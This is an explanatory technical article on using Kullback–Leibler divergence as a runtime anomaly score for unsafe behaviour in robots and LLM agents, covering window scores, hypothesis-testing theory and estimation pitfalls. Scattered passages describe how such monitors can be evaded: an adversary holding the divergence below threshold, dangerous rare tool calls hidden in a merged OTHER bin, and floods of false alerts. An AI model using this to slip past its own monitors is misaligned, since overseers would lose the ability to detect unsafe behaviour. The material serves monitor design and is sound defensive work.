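# Kullback–Leibler Divergence from a Reference Distribution as an Anomaly Score for Unsafe Behaviour in Autonomous Systems

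## What does a KL-divergence monitor measure?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, or a software agent in which a large language model (LLM) decides which tools to call. Engineers often attach a runtime monitor, a separate component that follows the system's behaviour during operation and raises an alarm when that behaviour looks wrong. One way to build a monitor is to record how the system behaves when nothing is wrong, then measure how far its current behaviour has moved from that record. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, quantifies this change. It is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ.

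Monitors of this sort exist because examples of failure are scarce. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a study of robots, describes the usual approach. Designers who have too few anomalies to train an ordinary classifier construct an anomaly score, which is meant to be larger the less normal the behaviour is, and then calibrate a threshold above which an observation counts as an anomaly. The KL divergence can serve as this score. It measures how unfamiliar the behaviour is, not how dangerous. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between classifiers, which use labelled examples of harm to judge whether something is safe, and anomaly detectors, which judge whether it resembles what they have seen before.

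### Behaviour as a distribution

A distribution over behaviour is a list of the things a system might do, with a probability for each. For example, a delivery robot might decide once a second whether to go, slow or stop. If it goes in 70% of its decisions over a week of trouble-free deliveries, slows in 25% and stops in 5%, those three numbers form the reference distribution, q, which represents nominal behaviour. An engineer could also build a distribution over the robot's states (its position, its speed), its sensor readings or, for a software agent, the tools it calls. For continuous quantities such as speed, a probability density replaces the list.

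The robot's three percentages leave out the circumstances in which it stopped. A finer description gives a separate distribution for each situation. *TraceAegis* (2025), a work on securing LLM agents, defines an agent's behaviour this way, as a policy, a rule that gives the next action based on the actions and observations so far. The distinction matters because two systems can have the same overall frequencies but choose differently in particular situations.

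The monitor compares the reference distribution with the observed distribution, p, which produces the system's current behaviour. Since p can't be measured directly, the monitor estimates it from a window of the n most recent observations. The estimate is written p̂. If the robot makes one decision a second, a window of 200 decisions covers a little over three minutes. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose windows of 200 tool calls and 300 transaction outcomes for software agents that handle payments, but they have not yet tested the design empirically.

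### The calculation

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over draws from p, of the logarithm of p divided by q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

The sum runs over everything the system might do. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The total is never negative, although individual terms may be.

Suppose that in the latest window the robot goes in 50% of its decisions, slows in 30% and stops in 20%. For simplicity, we treat these frequencies as p itself.

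| Action | Reference q | Observed p | p ln(p/q) | q ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.168 | 0.236 |
| Slow | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.055 | −0.046 |
| Stop | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 | −0.069 |
| Total (nats) | | | 0.164 | 0.121 |

So D(p‖q) is 0.164 nats, or 0.236 bits. The largest term is the one for stopping, which the robot now does four times as often as before, and that term alone exceeds the total. Swapping the distributions gives a D(q‖p) of 0.121 nats (0.174 bits), and the largest term is then the one for going. The two values differ because D(p‖q) weights the logarithms by how often the robot takes each action now, while D(q‖p) weights them by how often it used to.

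The direction of the divergence determines which changes the monitor detects. If the robot loses the ability to stop, so that it goes in 75% of decisions and slows in 25%, D(p‖q) is only 0.052 nats, less than a third of the score for the robot that stopped too often. By convention, an action with p = 0 contributes nothing to the sum. D(q‖p) is infinite, because stopping has a positive probability in the reference and zero probability in the current behaviour. A monitor that uses D(p‖q) is therefore more sensitive to behaviour that has become more common than to behaviour that has vanished, even when the missing behaviour is braking. Marín and Chaudhary put the current window first, as does *Cyber Dynamics I* (2026), which compares current network traffic with a benign baseline.

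D(p‖q) itself becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the robot does something absent from the reference. If the robot reverses, which it never did in the reference week, then q is zero for reversing and p is positive, so the ratio p/q has no finite value. One reversal among 200 decisions gives the same infinite score as a hundred, so the score can't distinguish rare new behaviour from frequent new behaviour. In practice, engineers reserve a small probability for actions that the reference lacks. Other ways of encoding behaviour can miss new actions entirely. One of the representations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) counts how often an agent calls each tool that appeared in training. A run that uses only unfamiliar tools becomes a row of zeros, with no record of the new tools.

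The separate terms of the sum provide a crude diagnosis. They show that the robot's score comes from stopping, but not whether a crowd, a dirty sensor or a software fault made it stop. *Cyber Dynamics I* makes the same distinction between a deviation score, which can mark a window as unusual, and other measurements, which help explain why.

### Four scores under one name

Engineers use the phrase "KL-divergence anomaly score" for at least four different comparisons. These have little in common beyond the formula, so a score of 0.2 nats in one cannot be used to interpret a score of 0.2 nats in another.

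The robot calculation above is a window score, which compares the frequencies in a recent window with stored nominal data. Marín and Chaudhary's monitor and the network monitor in *Cyber Dynamics I* also use window scores. A window score describes behaviour in aggregate, so it cannot be used to assess a single action, and it does not depend on the order of actions.

An encoder score is computed from a single input, so it needs no window. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes one for the camera of a simulated car. The detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a few latent variables and reconstructs the image from them. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The detector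 computes the KL divergence of that distribution from a standard normal distribution, which is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats. A latent variable with σ = 1 scores 0 nats if μ = 0 and 2 nats if μ = 2. The detector averages these scores over five latent variables that the researchers selected from thirty.

The encoder's output expresses its uncertainty about one image, and the reference, a standard normal distribution, is a modelling choice that the designers made before they collected any data. Neither distribution describes how often the car behaves in a particular way. An encoder that returned the standard normal for every image would carry no information about the images, so even ordinary images can score above zero. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore rank each score against the scores of 2,000 images held back from the training scenes, instead of judging an image by its raw score alone.

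A self-consistency score uses the system's own recent past as the reference. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied robot policies that predict a sequence of future actions, carry out the first few, and then predict again. If a policy plans sixteen steps and executes eight, its next plan overlaps the old one on the remaining eight. The monitor samples a batch of plans at each prediction, estimates the distance between successive distributions on the overlapping steps, and adds up these distances over the run. KL divergence is one of several distances that can be used. The score grows large when a robot's plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. It stays low when successive plans agree on putting an object down in the wrong place, so Agia and colleagues added a second detector for such failures. The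 method uses records of successful runs only to set the threshold.

A trusted-policy score compares the monitored policy with one that people have already judged acceptable. At each state the monitored policy reaches, the monitor computes the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, then summarises the results over the run, for instance by their mean. Suppose a person steps in front of the delivery robot. The trusted policy stops with probability 0.80, slows with 0.15 and goes with 0.05, while the monitored policy stops with probability 0.05, slows with 0.15 and goes with 0.80. The divergence in that state is 2.08 nats. If the monitored policy also stops without reason on empty pavements, its overall frequencies can still match the window score's reference of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which would make that score exactly zero. The sharper comparison requires a trusted policy that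 can be queried in every state that matters.

### False alarms and AUROC

Adding a threshold to a score makes it a monitor. The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm while behaviour is nominal. This rate is hard to interpret unless we know whether it is per window, per conversation or per run. Feng and colleagues give the example of a threshold that 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed. Agia and colleagues bound the probability of any false alarm over an entire successful run. If the delivery robot evaluated a new window every 200 seconds around the clock, a rate of 1% per window would produce about four false alarms a day, whereas a rate of 1% per run would mean a false alarm in one in a hundred deliveries.

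Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of observations between the start of abnormal behaviour and the alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats LLM monitoring as a change-point detection problem, where the aim is to detect a shift from a baseline distribution as early as possible while limiting false alarms.

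Researchers who want to compare scores without fixing a threshold often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. For example, if three normal windows score 0.02, 0.05 and 0.18 nats and two abnormal windows score 0.16 and 0.30, five of the six normal–abnormal pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 83%. Yet a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any normal window catches at most one of the two abnormal ones. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* calls for testing detectors with their thresholds in place for a similar reason. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review for safety engineers, Hodge, Paterson and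 Habli (2025) recommend that requirements specify a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, so that developers have a definite target.

### What the monitor takes for granted

An engineer has to make four assumptions to draw a conclusion about safety from any of these scores. The first is that the reference is representative and itself safe. Hodge and colleagues ask that the data behind a safety-critical component be complete, relevant, accurate and balanced with respect to the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the developers claim the system is safe. A record of dry summer days is incomplete if the robot also works in snow. The conditions are harder to specify for LLM systems because the prompts, the model, the retrieval system and the available tools can all drift. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points out this problem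 and adds that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that keep learning.

Even a complete record describes only what the system did. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, distinguishes normal behaviour, which data can describe, from intended behaviour, which people have to prescribe. If the robot cut across a cycle lane every day of the reference week, doing so again adds nothing to the score. Onnes would prefer monitors to check a system against explicit human expectations, but doubts that KL divergence is of much use for this, because calculating it exactly requires running both the system and the model of human expectations for every possible outcome. A window score avoids that computation by estimating the divergence from observed behaviour, so it covers only situations that occur.

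The monitored variables must also distinguish hazardous behaviour from normal behaviour. Marín and Chaudhary describe an agent that makes a normal transfer of $4,800, then four more in a row to the same destination. Together, the transfers are structuring, a fraud that splits a large payment to keep each part under a regulatory threshold. In a distribution over tool calls, they appear as five ordinary transfers. Their design detects this pattern with a separate component that matches sequences of actions. The robot example has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because "go" covers both a walking pace and a sprint.

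The window must be long enough to estimate p and short enough that an anomalous episode fills a good part of it. *Effectiveness Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that methods which compare a newly estimated model of behaviour with a normal one need many observations, and that a brief anomaly may be averaged out or missed. Suppose the robot stops for 20 consecutive decisions and otherwise keeps to its nominal proportions. D(p‖q) is 0.019 nats in a window of 400 decisions and 0.905 nats in a window of 40. The shorter window gives a much higher score, but it is expected to contain only two stops under normal conditions, so one or two extra stops by chance shift the estimate considerably.

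The last assumption is that unusual behaviour tends to be unsafe. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which uses KL divergence in both directions as a self-consistency score, states the hypothesis that large statistical distances correlate with later policy failure. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call detecting unfamiliar inputs a proxy for detecting errors. How good a proxy it is depends on the system and the hazard.

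## Why should KL divergence indicate abnormal behaviour?

Statisticians would treat the monitor's task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the latest n observations came from the reference distribution q, and the alternative is that they came from some other distribution. The main theoretical argument for using the KL divergence as a score is that, if the observations are independent, it appears in the calculations for this test without anyone having to choose it as a measure of distance.

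### The score as a likelihood ratio

Take any candidate distribution r. The probability that r gives to a sequence of independent observations is the product r(x₁)r(x₂)…r(xₙ). Action x occurs n·p̂(x) times in the window, so the logarithm of this product is n Σ p̂(x) log r(x). Subtracting the same expression for q gives the log-likelihood ratio between the two:

n Σ p̂(x) log [ r(x) / q(x) ] = n [ D(p̂‖q) − D(p̂‖r) ]

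The last term is never negative and is zero only when r equals p̂, so the ratio is largest when r is the observed distribution p̂, where it equals n·D(p̂‖q). A generalised likelihood-ratio test compares the null hypothesis with the best-fitting alternative. *Universal and Composite Hypothesis Testing via Mismatched Divergence* (Unnikrishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2009) uses this identity to show that a threshold on D(p̂‖q) is such a test. Because the test allows every distribution over the categories as an alternative, the engineer does not have to list the ways the system might go wrong.

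Suppose the delivery robot goes 100 times, slows 60 times and stops 40 times in a window of 200 decisions. The score is 0.164 nats, so the log-likelihood ratio for the whole window is 32.7 nats. The window is therefore about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ times as probable under the observed frequencies as under the reference distribution.

That number is not the odds that the robot is faulty. The alternative was fitted to the same data, so it always fits them at least as well as the reference does. Even an ordinary window with 136 goes, 52 slows and 12 stops gives a ratio of 1.33 to 1 against the reference. The ratio also leaves out how often robots develop faults and how often a busy street makes a healthy robot stop.

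### Stein's lemma

The two directions of the divergence have separate meanings when the abnormal behaviour is known in advance. Suppose engineers have found that a dirty sensor makes the robot go, slow and stop with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. To distinguish this distribution p from the reference q, they can add up log(p/q) over the observations and raise an alarm if the total is high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 shows that no other test with the same false-alarm probability misses the fault less often.

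Each stop adds 1.39 nats to the total, each slow adds 0.18, and each go subtracts 0.34. On average, the total rises by D(p‖q) = 0.164 nats per decision if the sensor is dirty and falls by D(q‖p) = 0.121 nats if the robot is healthy. Each divergence is therefore the average rate at which evidence builds up for the correct explanation.

Stein's lemma turns these speeds into error rates:

- With the false-alarm probability fixed, the smallest achievable chance of a miss falls like exp(−n·D(q‖p)).
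- With the miss probability fixed, the smallest achievable chance of a false alarm falls like exp(−n·D(p‖q)).

Misses depend on an average over nominal behaviour because a fixed false-alarm probability of, say, 1% puts the threshold close to where nominal windows usually fall. The monitor then misses the fault only if the faulty robot happens to produce a window that looks nominal. D(q‖p) measures how unlikely the faulty distribution p is to produce windows typical of the nominal distribution q.

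For the dirty sensor, exp(−n·D(q‖p)) is 0.24% at n = 50 and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at n = 200, while exp(−n·D(p‖q)) is 0.028% and 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. These values show how fast the error probabilities fall as n grows, but they are not the error probabilities themselves. The difference is easy to check with a simpler monitor that counts only stops. If it raises an alarm at six or more stops in 50 decisions, its false-alarm probability is 3.8% and its miss probability is 4.8%. The exponential formula gives a miss probability of 0.9%, about a fifth of the true value. The lemma gives only the exponential rate at which the error probability falls with n, and leaves out any factor that changes more slowly than exponentially.

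The lemma also clarifies the case of the robot that can no longer stop, for which D(p‖q) is only 0.052 nats and D(q‖p) is infinite. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a window contains no stops never misses this fault, which is reflected in the infinite divergence. Its false-alarm probability for a window of n decisions is 0.95ⁿ, because a healthy robot sometimes makes n decisions without stopping. That probability is 36% for 20 decisions, but only 0.0035% for 200. A score of 0.052 nats per decision is therefore weak evidence in a short window and strong evidence in a long one, since it adds up to 10.3 nats over 200 decisions.

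### Sanov's theorem and Hoeffding's test

Engineers seldom know p in advance, but Sanov's theorem requires only the reference q. It gives the rate at which nominal behaviour produces misleading windows, and a counting argument shows why. Under q, any single sequence of n observations with frequencies p̂ has probability exp(−n[H(p̂) + D(p̂‖q)]), where H(p̂) = −Σ p̂(x) log p̂(x) is the entropy of the frequencies. There are roughly exp(n·H(p̂)) such sequences. Multiplying this count by the probability of each sequence cancels the entropy, so the chance of seeing the frequencies p̂ is roughly exp(−n·D(p̂‖q)).

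A set of possible windows can include many different action frequencies, but the most likely of these dominates the set's probability as n grows. Sanov's theorem states that this probability falls like exp(−n·D*), where D* is the smallest divergence from q within the set. For example, a healthy robot is most likely to produce a window with at least 20% stops by stopping exactly 20% of the time and keeping its usual ratio of goes to slows. That distribution has a divergence of 0.140 nats, less than the dirty-sensor robot's 0.164, so the probability of the whole set falls like exp(−0.140n).

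In 1965 Wassily Hoeffding studied the test that follows from this, which raises an alarm when a window's divergence D(p̂‖q) is at least a threshold η. By Sanov's theorem, the false-alarm probability falls like exp(−nη). The test requires q and η, but not p.

Unnikrishnan and colleagues explain that, among all tests whose false-alarm probability falls at least as fast as exp(−nη), Hoeffding's test achieves the fastest possible exponential decline in the probability of a miss. This holds for every p, even when the competing tests are designed by someone who knows p. The rate of decline is the smallest value of D(r‖p) among distributions r with D(r‖q) ≤ η. The larger this value, the less likely the faulty robot is to produce a window that falls just inside the threshold.

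For the dirty sensor, a threshold of 0.03 nats makes the miss probability fall at a rate of about 0.040 nats per decision. As the threshold approaches zero, this rate approaches 0.121, the value in Stein's lemma. For thresholds above 0.164 nats, the rate is zero because the faulty robot's typical score is below the threshold, so the monitor will usually miss the fault however long the window. Requiring very rare false alarms therefore makes misses more likely, even with an optimal test.

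This result is strong for large n but weak for any particular window, because it omits factors that grow or shrink more slowly than an exponential. In a window of 50 observations, those factors can matter more than the exponent.

### Too many categories

The slower factors have a serious effect when the monitor distinguishes many kinds of behaviour. With k categories, nominal data and large n, n·D(p̂‖q) is distributed approximately as half a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so its mean and variance are both about (k − 1)/2. The score of a system operating normally is therefore positive on average, and it fluctuates more as categories are added.

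With three actions and a window of 200, the robot's nominal score has a mean of 0.005 nats and a standard deviation of 0.005. If the engineer also records which of seven kinds of place the robot is in, there are 21 combinations of action and place, and the mean rises to 0.050 nats and the standard deviation to 0.016. Unnikrishnan and colleagues point out that a higher threshold can compensate for the increase in the mean, but they regard the variance as the more serious flaw because no threshold removes it.

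Sanov's exponent also becomes a poor guide to the false-alarm probability as the number of categories grows. With three categories, the chi-squared approximation equals exp(−nη), the estimate from Sanov's theorem. But when Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated the test with 20 equally likely categories, the chi-squared approximation was close to the true false-alarm probability, while the Sanov estimate was far off.

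Their remedy is to consider fewer alternatives. It starts from another way of writing the divergence:

D(p‖q) = max over f of { E_p[f] − log E_q[exp(f)] }

Here f assigns a number to each category, and E_p and E_q are averages under p and q. When p and q cover the same categories, the maximum occurs at f = log(p/q). The mismatched divergence takes the maximum over a smaller family of functions, chosen by the engineer and described by d parameters, so it can't exceed the full divergence. Its nominal variance grows with d instead of with k − 1, so an engineer can keep a fine-grained record of behaviour with less noise than the full divergence would have.

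Suppose the family consists of multiples of a single function, which is 1 when the robot stops and 0 otherwise. In a window of 200, the nominal score then has a mean of 0.0025 nats and a standard deviation of 0.0035, whether the record has three categories or 21. The dirty-sensor robot scores 0.140 nats, only slightly less than the full divergence of 0.164. However, a robot that slows where it used to go, but stops as often as before, scores zero.

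This example amounts to merging categories, which Unnikrishnan and colleagues prove is a special case of their method. Other families of functions can encode more, such as a known pattern of faults or the assumption that similar speeds should have similar likelihood ratios. The restricted test is guaranteed to have the same optimal error exponents as Hoeffding's only when the log-likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the chosen functions. *Feature Extraction for Universal Hypothesis Testing via Rank-constrained Optimization* (2010) therefore calls the choice of functions critical, and adds that a suitable choice can make the test robust to errors in the reference.

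The choice of function also lets engineers use what they know about hazards. A function that counts decisions to go while a pedestrian is close focuses the test on that hazard, whereas the unrestricted score spreads its sensitivity over every change in behaviour, most of which may be harmless. However, engineers must know about the hazard in advance, which loses part of the advantage of testing against every alternative at once.

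### Comparing transitions

All of these results assume that the order of the observations carries no information. Zhang and Paschalidis (2017), in *Statistical Anomaly Detection via Composite Hypothesis Testing for Markov Models*, relax this assumption. They model normal behaviour as a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the current one. The monitor counts pairs of consecutive symbols and computes

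Σ p̂(i, j) log [ p̂(j | i) / q(j | i) ]

where p̂(i, j) is the fraction of pairs in which j follows i, and p̂(j | i) is the fraction of occurrences of i that j follows. In effect, the monitor computes one divergence for each current action and averages them according to how often each action occurs.

Suppose a healthy robot makes each decision independently, with the usual probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A software fault then makes it repeat its previous action half of the time and choose afresh otherwise. Its long-run action frequencies stay the same, so a score based on single actions is zero apart from sampling noise. However, after going, the robot goes again with probability 0.85 instead of 0.70 and stops with probability 0.025 instead of 0.05. After stopping, it stays stopped with probability 0.525 instead of 0.05. These changes give a transition score of 0.166 nats, about as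 large as the score for the dirty sensor. The fault is relevant to safety because a robot that repeats itself may keep going when it should brake.

Hoeffding's test remains asymptotically optimal in this setting, but the number of categories becomes a bigger problem, since k actions produce k² pairs. Zhang and Paschalidis suggest estimating the reference from at least 500k² observations. At one decision per second, that takes 75 minutes for three actions (4,500 decisions) and about 61 hours for 21 combinations of action and place (220,500 decisions).

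They also used Sanov's exponent to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% in a simulation with four states and 50 observations. The actual rate was 40.2%. A threshold based on a central-limit approximation gave a rate of 0.2% and still detected 88.5% of the abnormal sequences. Both thresholds were applied to the same test statistic, so the error came from treating the exponent as a probability.

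### Choosing what to monitor

Stein's lemma can also guide the choice of which signals to monitor when examples of abnormal operation are available. An engineer can compute the divergence between each candidate signal's distributions in normal and abnormal operation, then monitor the signals with the largest divergences.

Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, did this for a web service that runs as several copies on different machines. A controller on each machine estimates whether an attacker has compromised its copy and decides when to replace it. The researchers ran ten types of intrusion on a testbed that collects hundreds of metrics at every time step, and computed D(healthy‖compromised) for each metric, which is D(q‖p) in the notation used here. By Stein's lemma, this direction governs missed intrusions when the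 false-alarm probability is fixed.

Alerts from an intrusion detection system had the largest divergence of any metric, which isn't surprising because this software is built to detect signs of an attack. Still, the result shows that the ranking can pick out a useful signal from a large collection. The ranking holds only for the intrusions that the researchers ran, however, and it needs examples of attacks, which Hoeffding's test does not. Hammar and Stadler also warn that an attacker could generate large numbers of false alerts to trigger needless recoveries, so even a signal that separates past attacks well may be open to manipulation.

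Ranking signals one at a time can also discard signals that reveal a fault only in combination. Suppose the delivery robot is near a pedestrian in half of its decisions. A healthy robot moves slowly in 90% of those decisions and fast in 90% of the others, while a faulty robot does the reverse. Both move fast half of the time, so the divergence is zero for speed alone and for distance alone, and a ranking would put both signals at the bottom. The divergence for the pair is 1.76 nats. An engineer who knows that speed near people is dangerous would keep both signals whatever their individual scores.

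### Where real behaviour departs from the theory

Independence is usually the first condition to fail. A robot waiting at a crossing may stop for 30 consecutive seconds, and those 30 decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30. Suppose the robot normally repeats its previous action half of the time. The variance of its action frequencies is then three times what it would be if decisions were independent, so a window of 200 decisions carries about as much information about them as 67 independent decisions. Under the chi-squared approximation, the false-alarm probability rises from exp(−nη) to exp(−nη/3), and a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 1,000 windows gives one in ten. Comparing transitions accounts for dependence on the previous action, but not for longer patterns, such as a traffic light's cycle.

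The theory also assumes that q is known exactly. In practice q is an estimate, and nominal behaviour drifts. If a healthy robot stops in 6% of its decisions this month instead of 5%, and goes in 69% instead of 70%, the divergence from the old reference is 0.001 nats. That difference is too small to detect in a window of 200 decisions, but over 20,000 decisions, about five and a half hours, it adds up to 20 nats, and the test decisively rejects a healthy robot. More data makes this problem worse because the test checks whether the distribution is exactly q. For systems whose normal behaviour varies, Zhang and Paschalidis keep a set of references and raise an alarm only if the window is far from all of them. This helps with variations that someone has recorded.

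Finally, the theorems assume that a single alternative p generates the whole window. Real faults begin partway through, so earlier nominal decisions dilute the score until the fault fills the window, which is one source of detection delay. An adversary is harder to detect, since one who knows the threshold can keep the divergence below it. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for each fixed p as n grows, so it does not cover an attacker who moves closer to q as the window gets longer.

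## How is the divergence estimated from a limited record of behaviour?

An estimator computes the score from the window and the stored reference record. Counting works for behaviour that falls into a few categories. Continuous signals such as speed and distance need either binning or a density-based method.

### Counting and empty categories

The plug-in estimator divides each count by the number of observations and puts the resulting frequencies into the formula for D(p‖q). With binned continuous signals, it compares two histograms. It needs a reasonable number of observations in every category, and it returns an infinite score when the window contains an action that the reference lacks.

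Additive smoothing keeps the divergence finite when an observed category is missing from the reference. The engineer adds a constant a to every count in the reference, so a category with c of the m reference observations gets the probability (c + a)/(m + ka), where k is the number of categories. Suppose the delivery robot's reference holds 10,000 decisions, none of them a reversal, and the robot then reverses once in a window of 200. With a = 0.5, reversing contributes 0.023 nats to the divergence. If the engineer instead assigns reversing a reference probability of 10⁻⁸, it contributes 0.066 nats. The data don't determine which value is right, so the score for new behaviour depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

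Zhou, Gueaieb and Spinello (2024), in *A Model-Free Kullback-Leibler Divergence Filter for Anomaly Detection in Noisy Data Series*, list other remedies. One is to omit the terms where q is zero, which they consider acceptable if there are few such bins. This is a bad idea for a safety monitor, because those terms measure the new behaviour. If the robot reversed in half of its decisions and otherwise kept its usual proportions, the remaining terms would sum to −0.35 nats, a lower score than a healthy robot gets.

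Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from their average. The average is positive wherever either distribution is, so the score is always finite, with a maximum of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It needs no smoothing constant. One reversal in 200 decisions gives 0.002 nats, and 100 reversals give 0.216. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends this divergence when some categories are small.

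Another option is to merge rare categories. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the 50 most frequent categories of each variable and puts the rest into a single bin called OTHER. A new action then falls into OTHER, which usually already has some probability. The drawback is that a software agent could replace one rare tool call with a far more dangerous one without changing the score, provided both fall into OTHER.

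None of these remedies recovers the true divergence, because the counts alone do not determine it. Most records of 10,000 decisions will not contain an action whose probability is one in a million or one in a billion, yet the two probabilities imply different divergences. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that, without further assumptions, every estimator has an unbounded worst-case error, even with two categories. The divergence can be estimated if the ratio p/q has a known upper limit u. For k categories, the window then needs more than about k/ln k observations and the reference more than about u·k/ln k. If some action may have become 50 times as common as before, the reference should therefore be roughly 50 times as long as the window.

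### Why healthy behaviour scores above zero

Even when every category is well filled, the plug-in estimate is too high on average. The frequencies in a window differ from q by chance, and a difference in either direction makes the divergence positive. For small differences,

D(p̂‖q) ≈ ½ Σ [p̂(x) − q(x)]² / q(x)

If the behaviour is nominal and the observations are independent, the expected squared difference for category x is q(x)[1 − q(x)]/n. Substituting this gives ½ Σ [1 − q(x)]/n. The probabilities q(x) sum to one, so the total is (k − 1)/(2n) nats. For the delivery robot, with three actions and a window of 200, this is 0.005 nats, the same value found earlier from the chi-squared distribution. Ba derives that limiting distribution from the same expansion.

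A faulty robot's score has about the same bias. Its expected score is exactly D(p‖q) plus the expected value of D(p̂‖p), and the second term is again about (k − 1)/(2n). An engineer can therefore subtract the bias, but the score still varies from window to window. Dependence between observations makes the bias larger. For the robot that repeats its previous action half of the time, the bias triples to 0.015 nats.

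A reference estimated from m observations adds its own noise, which raises the bias to about (k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m). The 1/m term is negligible when the reference record is long, but it doubles the bias if the monitor compares this hour with the previous one. Ba simulated a test that ignores this added noise, using the sum of the divergences in both directions. With five categories and two samples of equal size, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate raised false alarms in about 32% of comparisons.

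### Several variables at once

The number of categories grows quickly when an engineer bins several variables jointly. Suppose the robot's monitor uses ten bins each for speed, distance to the nearest pedestrian and steering angle. With speed alone, the bias is 0.02 nats in a window of 200 observations. Speed and distance together have 100 cells and a bias of about 0.25 nats, which already exceeds the true divergence of 0.164 nats for the robot with the dirty sensor. All three variables make 1,000 cells, most of which must be empty in any window of 200. The bias formula no longer applies with so few observations per cell. It would give 2.5 nats, whereas a healthy robot's average score is about 1.7 nats if the cells are equally likely.

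Scoring each variable separately and adding the results keeps the bias to 0.07 nats, but misses any change in how the variables relate to one another, such as the earlier fault in which the robot drove fast near pedestrians and slowly elsewhere. Averaging the scores, as *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* does with its categorical variables, also dilutes a change in a single variable. A divergence of 0.2 nats in one variable out of twenty becomes an average of 0.01.

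*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) adds a joint test for this reason. Two of its detectors test for changes in the mean and the shape of individual variables, and a third measures how many observations are outliers in the joint space. The system raises an alarm only when all three are triggered. A fault that changed only the relation between variables should not trigger the first two, so the system would miss the kind of change the joint test was added to find.

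A compromise is to bin jointly only the variables whose combination matters for a known hazard. For example, three bins each for speed and distance to a pedestrian give nine cells and a bias of 0.02 nats in the estimated divergence.

### A drift detector from a textbook

Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short program that compares training observations with deployment logs, one variable at a time. It divides the combined range of the two samples into 30 equal bins and computes each sample's density in each bin. It then adds 10⁻⁸ to every density, rescales each sample's densities to sum to one, and computes the KL divergence. A variable counts as drifted if the divergence exceeds 0.10 nats. Bista presents the book's listings as teaching examples and sketches, not finished software. The result can depend heavily on small choices, such as the number of bins and the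 constant added to each density.

The program passes the training data as the first argument, so it computes D(reference‖observed), the reverse of the order used for the robot's score. Two cases with bins of width 1 and plenty of data show the effect:

| Change in deployment | Score as printed (nats) | Score with arguments swapped (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A bin that held 1% of the training data is now empty | 0.128 | 0.010 |
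| 9% of observations fall in a bin that training never reached | 0.094 | 1.36 |

In the first case, the empty bin alone contributes 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁸), or 0.138 nats, and the slight increase in the other bins subtracts 0.010. One sparse bin is therefore enough to raise the alarm, even without drift, since a bin with a true probability of 1% is empty in 13% of healthy samples of 200 independent observations.

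In the second case, the new values add almost nothing to the score directly, because the program weights each logarithm by the training density. The score rises only because the familiar bins have lost 9% of their share, and it stays below the threshold however extreme the new values are. A monitor for unsafe behaviour usually needs to give priority to new values instead. Ba also puts the current data first by default, because that order matches the likelihood-ratio test and shows whether current data have moved away from the training data.

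The smoothing constant also makes the score depend on the units of measurement. A density has units, so the effect of adding 10⁻⁸ to it depends on the width of the bins in those units. If distances are in metres and the bins are one metre wide, the empty bin contributes 0.138 nats. If the engineer records the same distances in millimetres, the bins are 1,000 units wide and the contribution falls to 0.069 nats, so the score no longer triggers the alarm. Adding the constant to counts or probabilities would avoid this.

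With a pooled range, one bad reading can also hide changes in all the others. Suppose speeds normally lie between 0 and 3 metres per second, and a faulty sensor reports 300 once in 200 deployment readings. Each bin is now 10 metres per second wide, so every ordinary speed falls into the first. The score is 0.005 nats, however much the speeds between 0 and 3 have changed. Fixing the bins from the training data, with an extra bin at each end for values outside the range, would solve this.

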